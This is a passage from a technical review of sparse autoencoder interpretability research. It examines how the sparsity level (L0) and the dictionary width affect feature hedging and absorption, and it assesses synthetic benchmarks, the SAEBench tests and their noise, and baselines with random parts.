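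In a different test, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for a word's true first letter and switching on the latent for another letter. This worked best at a higher L0, about 75 to 150, and better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. Intervening on a general concept may therefore require a different dictionary from detecting it.

Reducing width can also limit absorption, but a dictionary that is too narrow mixes correlated features together, which is called feature hedging. Changing L0 or width does not remove the need to check a latent against a probe when a general concept matters, for example when an auditor needs to find every instance of a behaviour.

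## Wrong features from too few or too many active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features active in the data, which they call the true L0. They claim that a dictionary with a lower or higher L0 learns latents that mix several features. Papers on SAEs usually present L0 as a trade-off instead, plotting it against reconstruction error so that readers can choose any dictionary sparse enough for their purpose. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, lowering L0 changes what the remaining latents mean, as well as leaving some features out of the reconstruction.

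### How hedging lowers the error

The mixing at low L0 is a form of feature hedging, and a small calculation shows why training produces it. Suppose features A and B are perpendicular directions of length 1, and B is active with probability q when A is active. Only one latent may fire, and it fires at strength 1 whenever A is active.

If the latent adds A alone, the squared error is 0 when B is absent and 1 when B is present, so the expected error is q. If it adds A + cB, the error is c² when B is absent and (1 − c)² when B is present. The expected error is then

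(1 − q)c² + q(1 − c)² = c² − 2qc + q

This error is smallest at c = q, where it equals q(1 − q). With q = 0.2, the true direction leaves an error of 0.20 and the mixture leaves 0.16. The mixture never reconstructs the activation correctly because it always adds a fifth of B, which is too much when B is absent and too little when B is present. But it has the lower loss because squared error penalises one large mistake more than several small ones.

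An SAE also has an offset that it adds to every reconstruction. Suppose B occurs without A with probability r. When A is absent, only the offset can supply B, and the best amount is r. When A is present, the offset and the latent should together supply q, so the latent's share is

c = q − r

The latent therefore includes a positive amount of B if B is more likely when A is present, and a negative amount if B is less likely. If the two features are independent, the latent includes none of B.

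Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, observed this pattern when they trained SAEs with a single latent on two synthetic features:

| How B relates to A | q | r | Predicted share of B | Share of B in the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | none |
| occurs only with A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | about a quarter of the A component |
| more likely with A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | positive, unless the L1 penalty was strong |
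| less likely with A | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | negative |

In the independent case, the offset learned B at a strength of 0.2, as the calculation predicts. The share in the second row is slightly above the prediction because a trained latent can also fire more strongly when B is present. Allowing for this raises the predicted share to 0.24.

A stronger L1 penalty removed the hedging only in the third row. In that row, mixing in B makes the latent fire slightly more often because it also responds to B alone, and the penalty discourages this extra firing. In the second and fourth rows, the mixture does not make the latent fire more often, so the penalty does not discourage it.

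Negative mixing may be the more widespread problem in language models, because most concepts are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" latent that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering a model by adding this latent to its activations would also push the model away from Harry Potter, and the negative of a feature's direction may not correspond to any concept. Steering with a latent that has positive components of several animals would push the model towards a dog, a cat and a bird at the same token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such mixtures help explain why steering with SAE latents often gives disappointing results.

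### Toy dictionaries with a known L0

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first tested their claim on synthetic data. One dataset had five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was correlated with the other four, which were otherwise unrelated.

A BatchTopK dictionary with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. A second dictionary, started from the correct solution and trained with an L0 of 1.8, moved away from it. Its latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first feature, but no components of one another. These components were negative when the correlation was negative and absent when there was no correlation. The mixing grew as L0 fell further, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features.

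A larger dataset had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries with 50 latents at three values of L0:

| L0 | What the dictionary learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | mixtures in every latent, worst for the most common features |
| 11 | all 50 features |
| 18 | many correct features, but also some mixtures |

They then limited the correct dictionary to five active latents and compared it with the wrong dictionary, which was trained at an L0 of 5. On 100,000 samples, the correct dictionary had a squared error of 4.88, while the wrong one had an error of 2.73.

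They therefore think plots of sparsity against reconstruction are misleading. At every L0 below 11, the trained dictionary had a lower error than the correct one. A researcher whose new training method recovered every feature would conclude from such a plot that it was worse than existing methods.

The comparison does force the correct dictionary to leave out active features. At an L0 of 11, the trained dictionary matches the correct one, and a wrong dictionary no longer looks better on the plot. But a researcher who trains a dictionary on a language model doesn't know the true L0, so they can't tell whether a lower error means better features or more hedging.

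### Why training leaves the correct solution

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that this can happen beyond a single dataset. Their first theorem covers two features and two latents, with only one latent allowed to fire at a time. In their example, feature A occurs alone 40% of the time, A and B occur together 40% of the time, and neither occurs the remaining 20%. The expected error is 0.40 with the true feature directions, but falls to 0.154 when A's direction is replaced with a mixture of 0.6 parts A to 0.4 parts B.

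This mixture is better than the true directions, but a dictionary with one latent for A alone and one for A and B combined would be better still, because it would reconstruct everything exactly. Too low an L0 can therefore lead to combined latents, as in feature splitting, as well as to hedging. Which one appears depends partly on whether the dictionary has spare latents.

The second theorem covers any number of features. Start from the correct dictionary, and tilt the latent for feature i slightly towards feature j by an amount ε. The tilt helps when latent i fires and feature j is active but left out because the limit on active latents has been reached. If P is the probability of this event and m_i and m_j are the strengths of the two features, the expected error changes at the rate

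−2P·E[m_i·m_j]

where E is the average over the cases in which the event occurs. In all other cases, the cost of the tilt grows only with ε². Suppose both strengths are 1 and P is 0.05. A tilt of 0.01 then saves about 0.001 and costs at most about 0.0002. A small enough tilt always lowers the error, so gradient-based training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

The proof assumes perpendicular features and an SAE that has no offsets and uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder. Because there is no offset, the theorem predicts positive mixing even between independent features that sometimes occur together. The experiments used SAEs with offsets and found no mixing between uncorrelated features, which fits the q − r calculation better. The theorem is therefore good evidence that too low an L0 distorts latents, but the q − r calculation, which includes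 an offset, is a better guide to which features get mixed.

### Why starting too low is worse than starting too high

Too high an L0 can let a dictionary learn mixed features without increasing its reconstruction error. Suppose features A and B never occur together, so the true L0 is 1, but the dictionary may use two latents at once. It could learn A − 0.2B and B − 0.2A. Adding 0.2 times the second latent to the first gives 0.96A, so slightly larger strengths reconstruct A exactly. The same method reconstructs B, so the mixed latents have the same error as the correct ones. Allowing only one active latent would rule out the mixed latents because their error would then be higher.

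So the correct dictionary is one of several equally good solutions when L0 is too high, but it isn't a solution when L0 is too low. This may explain why many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18 while none were at 5.

A dictionary also recovers more easily from an L0 that starts too high than from one that starts too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two dictionaries on the data with a true L0 of 11, changing L0 gradually over the first 25,000 steps and then holding it at 11 for the last 5,000. The dictionary that started at 20 learned the correct features. The one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end, apparently because training could not easily move it out of the solution it had reached. If L0 changes during training, it is therefore better to start high and lower it.

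### Too few latents in total

Hedging also occurs when a dictionary is too narrow, whatever its L0. Chanin and colleagues first described it in this form, and *Feature Hedging* includes a way to measure it in a language model:

1. Train a dictionary, then make a copy with 64 additional latents.
2. Continue training both versions on the same text.
3. Measure how much the original latents' directions differ between the two versions along the directions of the new latents.
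4. Subtract the value obtained with 64 random directions.

If an existing latent represents part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. In one case, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, and it came to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

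Hedging was far more severe in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it was still present at 65,536 latents. L0 had much less effect. Across L0 values from about 5 to 200, only very low ones seemed to increase hedging, and only in BatchTopK dictionaries.

The measure detects features that have no latent of their own, and adding 64 latents does not let more latents fire at once, so the measure is a poor test of mixing caused by low L0. This result is only weak evidence against the later claim that L0 is critical.

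The two causes also interact. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries with only 25 latents on the data with 50 features. They expected these to learn the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are active on average. The latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, although some mixing remained because of the width. The best L0 is therefore lower for a narrow dictionary than for a wide one, so a value chosen for one width may be wrong for another.

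The weights can help to tell hedging from absorption, because hedging adds the same foreign component to a latent's encoder and decoder.

### A diagnostic based on overlapping latents

If many latents contain a component of the same feature, their directions overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to look for a wrong L0 without knowing the true features. Their diagnostic is the average absolute cosine similarity between the decoder directions of all pairs of latents:

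c_dec = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs i < j

If two latents for unrelated features each have a share γ = 0.3 of a third feature mixed in, and their directions are scaled to length 1, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the share is positive in one latent and negative in the other, the similarity is −0.09. The average uses absolute values so that positive and negative similarities don't cancel.

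In the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into 40 dimensions, so that the features had to overlap. JumpReLU dictionaries showed a similar pattern. Their L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of sparsity coefficients, so this version of JumpReLU training partly reached the right value by itself.

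In a language model, c_dec can't reach zero. Even random directions in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017. The diagnostic is therefore useful only for comparing dictionaries trained on the same activations with different values of L0.

c_dec can also rise for reasons other than hedging. In the absorption example with "short", the absorbing latent adds s + h and has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the "starts with S" latent. Real features may also have similar directions because their meanings are related. A low c_dec shows that latents overlap little, but not that each one matches a feature.

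### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents and a range of L0 values on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared c_dec with performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a simple classifier can detect a known concept from a few latents.

In both models, c_dec rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near this "elbow". Above the elbow, Llama's curve had a clear minimum, while Gemma's stayed nearly flat over a wide range, with its lowest point somewhere in the flat part. For Gemma, the elbow was therefore a better guide for choosing L0 than the minimum.

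On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Classifiers using 16 latents again did best near the elbow. JumpReLU dictionaries lost much less accuracy than BatchTopK ones when L0 was too high.

A second analysis of this layer's BatchTopK dictionaries suggests why. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations onto every latent's decoder direction and plotted the distribution. A clean latent should have a projection near zero on most tokens, while a mixed one responds to many unrelated features.

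| L0 | Distribution of projections |
|---|---|
| 10 | wide |
| 200 | narrow |
| 750 | even narrower around zero, but with a large hump above 10 |
| 2,000 | wide |

They suspect that some latents were cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others were more mixed. The same L0 would then be too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU can correct this because it has a separate threshold for each latent, but BatchTopK can't because it applies one threshold to all of them.

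The evidence is much weaker for language models than for toy data. Nobody knows the true L0 of Gemma or Llama, so the sweeps can only show that two indirect measures agree. Sparse probing is also an imperfect measure, because a classifier with 16 latents can combine several narrow latents into a general concept. The L0 with the best probing score may therefore differ from the best L0 for reading one latent at a time. The first-letter tests on Gemma Scope, for example, gave the best F1 scores at an L0 of about 25 to 100.

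Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they tested only a few layers of two models and assumed that features are single directions. They also note that because some c_dec curves have a broad minimum, the diagnostic is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum, and that it tracks sparse probing results less well at high L0. They recommend using it alongside other tests where possible, and think it is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where researchers may have no labelled concepts to test.

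### Known features at a larger scale

A dataset with 50 features leaves out much of what makes language models difficult. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. A few features are common and most are rare. Nearly 11,000 of the features form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. The benchmark also includes random correlations between features.

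In one experiment, researchers trained dictionaries with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, using five methods. They paired each latent with the true feature closest to it in direction and checked whether the two were active on the same samples. Recall rose and precision fell as L0 increased, the same pattern as in the first-letter tests on Gemma.

No dictionary did well on both. The best F1 score was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka dictionary, while linear probes trained on the same activations with the correct labels averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect the features almost perfectly, but the latents were less accurate than the probes at every L0 in this range.

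Some of the gap may come from how the test counts firings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose each probe's threshold to maximise its F1 score, but counted a latent as firing at any activation above zero. A latent with a good direction but a poor threshold would score badly, although a user could correct the threshold by ignoring weak activations.

For benchmark experiments at a single L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 25, which seemed to suit most methods, so the benchmark does not show that 34 is the best setting. An L0 below 34 makes sense because the dictionaries have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, as in the experiment with 25 latents. Knowing the true L0 of the data is therefore not enough to choose the L0 of a dictionary.

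The results do support the warning about reconstruction plots. Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka dictionaries matched them best despite poor reconstruction. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, Matching Pursuit explained even more variance while its latents became worse. Stronger correlations between features generally raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1 scores, as expected from hedging.

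These results depend on how closely the synthetic data resembles a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess the number of features, their correlations and the depth of the hierarchies, and they warn that real activations may have properties nobody has thought to include. They treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement because a method that fails when every feature is a single direction is unlikely to work on a real model.

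### Failures at the correct L0

If L0 were the main obstacle, setting it correctly should be enough to recover the features in simple data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using data with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 features active. The dictionaries matched the data in both L0 (20) and width (3,200 latents).

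When every feature was active equally often, a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other methods failed because of how they were trained.

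In language models, some features are far more common than others, so Korznikov and colleagues ran a second test in which features appeared at rates from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. All four methods explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

A likely cause of this result is that rare features contribute little to the average error, so learning them reduces that error only slightly, even when L0 is set correctly. Hedging between correlated features can't explain the result because the features were independent, so q equals r and the predicted mixing is zero.

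Counting all features equally overstates the failure for typical activations. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, the 7% to 9% would account for 50% to 59% of all feature activity, and TopK's 43% for about 99%. A dictionary like the TopK one could therefore describe most of the activity at an ordinary token and still miss more than half of the features. The missing features would be rare, which matters if someone is looking for unusual behaviour.

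The setup is also unusually hard in that its features overlap heavily, because there are many of them in few dimensions. A rough formula in *SynthSAEBench* puts the overlap between a feature and its closest neighbour at √(ln N / D), for N features in D dimensions. This gives about 0.28 for Korznikov and colleagues' data and 0.11 for SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed to match roughly the overlap that a billion features would have in Gemma 2 2B. The 7% to 9% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many features a dictionary finds in a language model.

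Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four methods on SynthSAEBench at two values of L0. The similarity column shows how closely true and learned features match, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Method | Variance explained, L0 = 20 | Similarity, L0 = 20 | Variance explained, L0 = 100 | Similarity, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.644 | 94.7% | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.441 | 88.9% | 0.499 |
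| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.322 | 89.1% | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.309 | 84.0% | 0.375 |

Every method recovered the features better at an L0 of 100 than at 20, even though 20 is closer to the true value of 34. This fits the view that setting L0 too low does more harm than setting it too high. But the table has no dictionary with an L0 near 34, so it can't show whether the true value would have been best.

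Matryoshka dictionaries came last in this table, but they matched the features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests on the same data. The two teams used different training settings, which evidently matter as much as the choice of method. TopK's lead may not carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues found no similar advantage on Gemma 2 2B, so they consider the lead an artefact of the synthetic setup.

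Too low an L0 makes a dictionary learn wrong features when the true features are correlated, but the right L0 doesn't guarantee correct ones. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the title of *Sparse but Wrong* suggests.

### Concepts that are not single directions

All of these experiments assume that each feature is one direction, so that the number of active features is well defined. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts such as age, temperature, colour and the day of the week along curves or surfaces. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

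For such a concept, the number of active latents depends on how the dictionary divides it. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. A dictionary could use latents for the positive and negative directions of two axes, or it could tile the circle with latents that each cover a short arc:

| Latents for the circle | Active at a time | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
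| 4, along the axes | usually 2 | 0 |
| 7, evenly spaced | 1 | 6.4% |
| 70, evenly spaced | 1 | 0.07% |

The model uses one concept in every row, but that concept adds 2 to L0 in the first row and 1 in the others. Tiling becomes more attractive as the dictionary gets wider, because its error falls while its L0 stays at 1. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that trained SAEs can slightly lower their total loss by tiling a toy circle. The "correct" L0 for such data therefore depends on the dictionary's width and on whether a reader prefers coordinates or separate labels for morning, noon and evening.

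A learned dictionary may also miss a concept that needs many directions and instead capture a simpler one that occurs alongside it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses an idealised L1 objective in which a behaviour such as reasoning is spread over many dimensions while an associated word has a single direction. The share of the behaviour that remains after the penalty falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, because the penalty applies to each small coordinate separately. A latent that seems to represent reasoning may then respond only to words that often accompany it. The analysis shows how this could happen in a simplified model, but it doesn't cover full SAE training or measure how often the problem occurs.

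Even with curved concepts, L0 can be too low or too high. Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 latents on sparse mixtures of known shapes in 128 dimensions, and tested whether a small group of latents could reconstruct each shape. This worked best at an L0 of about 4. At lower values, the dictionary split the shapes across unrelated groups of latents. At higher values, many redundant latents fired at each point and individual latents became less specific, which they call dilution. Dictionaries for real language models also showed a mixture of shared coordinates and local tiles.

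They suggest looking for groups of latents that tend to fire together or to exclude one another, and interpreting each group as a whole. On synthetic data, this recovered the shapes even when no small group of latents captured them cleanly. Even if the elbow near an L0 of 200 in Gemma 2 2B marks the best setting for that layer, the model may use fewer than 200 concepts at each token, because several active latents may be coordinates of the same concept.

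## Choosing a sparsity level by sweeping it

Nobody can yet calculate the right L0 for a language model in advance, so researchers run a sweep, training dictionaries at several L0 values and comparing them. A sweep is only useful if the differences between dictionaries are larger than the noise in the tests. Two studies from 2026 suggest that on several standard tests they often aren't, which weakens some published advice about L0.

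### The procedure

1. Decide what the dictionary is for, which test will settle the choice, and how good the result has to be.
2. Fix the language model, layer, width, training method, training text and the order of the text.
3. Train dictionaries at L0 values that roughly double each time. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640.
4. Repeat the training from at least three random starting points (seeds), if only for the leading values.
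5. Measure the actual L0 of each dictionary, since methods with a sparsity penalty often miss their target. Then run the same tests on all of them.
6. Ignore differences smaller than the noise, and choose among the remaining values by purpose.

Sweeping six sparsity values with three seeds each means training 18 dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on an A100 GPU to train one dictionary with 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B, so 18 would take about 216 hours. Running all the SAEBench tests on a dictionary with about 16,000 latents takes about 110 minutes on a consumer GPU, plus two and a half hours of preparation that is done once for all the dictionaries. Testing 18 dictionaries of that size would therefore take only about 36 hours.

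A shorter pilot run can narrow the range before the full sweep. Karvonen and colleagues tested dictionaries during training and found that most scores were close to their final values after 50 million of the 500 million tokens. But a pilot may make low L0 values look worse than they would after full training, because in the Pythia results described earlier, short training made results much worse at an L0 of 8.

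The result applies only to the layer and width tested.

### What the SAEBench tests measure

In the largest published sweep of this kind, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, using seven methods, three widths and L0 values from 20 to about 1,000. Earlier sections covered three of their eight tests (loss recovered, automated interpretability and absorption). The other five use concepts that people have labelled.

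Sparse probing in SAEBench covers 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a text is in French. For each task, the evaluator finds the latents whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, then tests a simple classifier that uses only the top one, two or five. Classifiers using one dictionary latent clearly beat the baseline, which uses the best single coordinate of the raw activation and scored 0.65 on Gemma 2 2B.

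RAVEL tests whether someone can edit one fact without changing others. A trained mask selects some latents, and the evaluator copies their values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". After a perfect edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score, called disentanglement, averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

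Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training examples include only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. The evaluator sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

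If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time, an unbiased one 90%, and removing 20 latents raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 75%, the score is 15/30, or 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classifiers, for example one per profession. The evaluator removes the latents most important to one classifier, then subtracts the average drop in the other classifiers' accuracy from the drop in that classifier's accuracy. If accuracy falls by 20 percentage points on dentists and by an average of 2 on the other professions, the score is 0.18.

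The last test, unlearning, suppresses latents that fire on text about dangerous biology and checks whether the model forgets that subject but not others. Gemma 2 2B knew enough to be tested on only one of the existing question sets, and Karvonen and colleagues leave unlearning out of their summary of how scores vary with L0. For the other seven tests, they report these trends:

| Test | L0 with the best scores |
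|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | often low |
| Sparse probing | sometimes moderate |
| SCR | sometimes moderate |
| Loss recovered | high |
| Absorption | high |
| RAVEL | above 400 |
| TPP | above 400, with the clearest trend |

The results for RAVEL and TPP were surprising because most researchers use an L0 between 20 and 200. A low L0 may force several concepts into one latent, which would make them harder to separate. This fits the earlier example of a "blue square" latent, which can't be used to change the colour without also changing the shape.

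RAVEL scores may also rise with L0 simply because a dictionary with a high L0 reconstructs activations better and so damages the model less. Evaluators leave the reconstruction error out for RAVEL. For SCR and TPP, they typically add it back after changing the latents, so a poor reconstruction does little harm.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single L0 is best for every task, but that 50 to 150 is a reasonable compromise. They also argue against combining the tests into one score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. The range is therefore a judgement based on many charts, and someone who cares about only one test has little reason to follow it.

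### Probing results

Gao and colleagues had already found in 2024 that probing scores rise and then fall as L0 increases. This would be expected if a low L0 leaves concepts out or merges them, while a high L0 spreads them over many latents. But they described their probing measure as "quite noisy", even though it covered 61 tasks. In SAEBench, the scores also fell within a narrow range. The best scores with a single latent came from dictionaries trained with the older L1 penalty that had an L0 above 200, but those dictionaries did worse than others on most of the remaining tests.

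Kantamneni and colleagues built a larger suite of 113 tasks in 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) summarises their main finding that classifiers using latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations when training examples were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. A dictionary might have been expected to help in these conditions. A good probing score is therefore a reason to prefer one dictionary to another, but it doesn't justify using a dictionary as a detector.

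### Interpretability and steering

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more readable latents also work better for steering a model. They used 90 dictionaries of about 16,000 latents each, covering three language models, five training methods and six values of L0.

They gave each dictionary an automated interpretability score and a steering score. For steering, they took 100 latents per dictionary and had the model respond to ten instructions at six steering strengths. They used five instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0.

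To compare the two rankings, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree on half. Across all 90 dictionaries it was 0.30, so the more interpretable dictionary of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The relationship depended on L0:

| L0 | Agreement between interpretability and steering | p-value |
|---|---|---|
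| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Only the value for an L0 of 50 is statistically significant. Each row covers just 15 dictionaries from three different language models, so some of the agreement may come from differences between the models. The table compares dictionaries only with others at the same L0, so it doesn't show which L0 is best for steering. Elsewhere in the results, more interpretable dictionaries tended to steer better within each language model, and interpretability tended to fall as L0 rose. This weakly suggests that steering also gets somewhat worse at a high L0.

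Choosing the right latents made a larger difference. Wang and colleagues amplified each latent after the words "From my experience," and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changed. Keeping only latents with large changes raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33 for Gemma 2 2B, and at least doubled it for the other two models. They tried several selections per dictionary and kept the best, which probably exaggerates the gain. The size of the gain was almost unrelated to interpretability at any L0. For steering, it therefore makes sense to test individual latents before spending much effort on L0.

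Wang and colleagues also ran SAEBench tests on their dictionaries, and report that absorption was lowest when few latents were active. Karvonen and colleagues report the opposite, even though both teams studied layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The teams trained on different text, which may explain the disagreement. Anyone who needs a general concept to stay in one latent should measure absorption in their own sweep.

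### Which differences are real

Chanin, a SAEBench contributor, audited five of its tests and the version of the 113-task suite that its maintainers added later. The audit did not cover absorption or unlearning.

The first check was to repeat each test five times on the same public dictionary, a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed of the test. Any variation in the score is then noise. If one run has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of s√2. Since five repeats give only a rough estimate of s, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is

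2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93s

| Test | Average score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 tasks, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing, original tasks, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
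| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Suppose probing with one latent scores 0.72 at an L0 of 100 and 0.74 at 200. This 0.02 difference is well within the noise on the original tasks, so it gives no reason to prefer 200, but on the 113 tasks it would be five times the smallest reliable difference. For TPP with 10 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself.

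Averaging three runs per dictionary reduces the threshold to about 2.3s by the formula in the audit, and averaging five reduces it to about 1.5s. Chanin gives lower figures of 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from that formula.

These thresholds cover only the noise from testing. Retraining the same dictionary from a different seed adds more. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka dictionary from three seeds each and tested them throughout training. On the original probing test with one latent, the seed accounted for 71% of the variance in scores and the version for only 5%, so if each version had been trained only once, the differences between their scores would mostly have reflected the seed. On the 113-task suite, the seed accounted for 8% and the version for 27%.

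A large change in L0 should be easier to detect than those small variations. Another set of four dictionaries combined two training methods with L0 values of 50 and 100. Differences between these dictionaries in the 113-task score were five to seven times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints. The ratio was about two for automated interpretability and 14 for squared error. But the dictionaries differed in training method as well as L0, and each was trained with only one seed, so these results don't show that any test can distinguish an L0 of 50 from one of 100.

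### Where TPP and SCR fail

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin checked whether scores improve during training and whether they are higher for dictionaries known to be better. The second check used 35 dictionaries trained at L0 values from 15 to 45 on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic data with known features.

TPP did badly on both. When the evaluator removed 50 or more latents, scores fell during training for all four dictionaries in the set just described. When it removed 10, the scores were essentially uncorrelated (−0.03) with how closely the latents matched the true features.

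SCR with 10 latents removed did correlate with the match to the true features (0.65), but a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, the correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score worse. The correlation with 10 latents removed also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly features fire in the synthetic data. Each of those variants had only five trained dictionaries, so the exact values are unreliable, but a test whose correlation with quality can disappear so easily is a poor guide. Chanin recommends not using either test.

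Sparse probing did much better, with correlations between about 0.5 and 0.9 for features that the dictionaries were wide enough to learn. However, it tracked whether latents had the right directions more closely than whether they fired at the right times. A classifier can set its own threshold, so a latent that also fires weakly on many unrelated texts can score almost as well as one that doesn't. In most of the synthetic dictionaries, latents fired less accurately once L0 was too high, while their directions stayed about as accurate. Probing can therefore make a high L0 look better than it is for someone who reads latents directly and treats every activation as meaningful.

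The audit weakens several recommendations:

- The case for an L0 above 400 loses TPP, which showed the clearest trend, and now rests on RAVEL.
- The case for a moderate L0 loses SCR and depends mainly on sparse probing. The original probing tasks are too noisy to locate a peak unless the differences are large or the evaluator averages several runs.
- The compromise of 50 to 150 loses two of its seven tests. Of the remaining five, loss recovered, absorption and RAVEL were better at a high L0, and only interpretability was often better at a low one. The upper limit of 150 therefore has less support than it seemed to.

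### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic doubt. If high scores show that a dictionary has learned the model's features, a dictionary that was prevented from learning them should score much lower. They trained three such baselines:

- In the first, the decoder directions are random and never change. Only the rest of the dictionary learns.
- In the second, the decoder directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
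- In the third, the encoder directions are random and never change. The dictionary learns only its thresholds and its decoder.

The table gives average results over three seeds for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
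| Random decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

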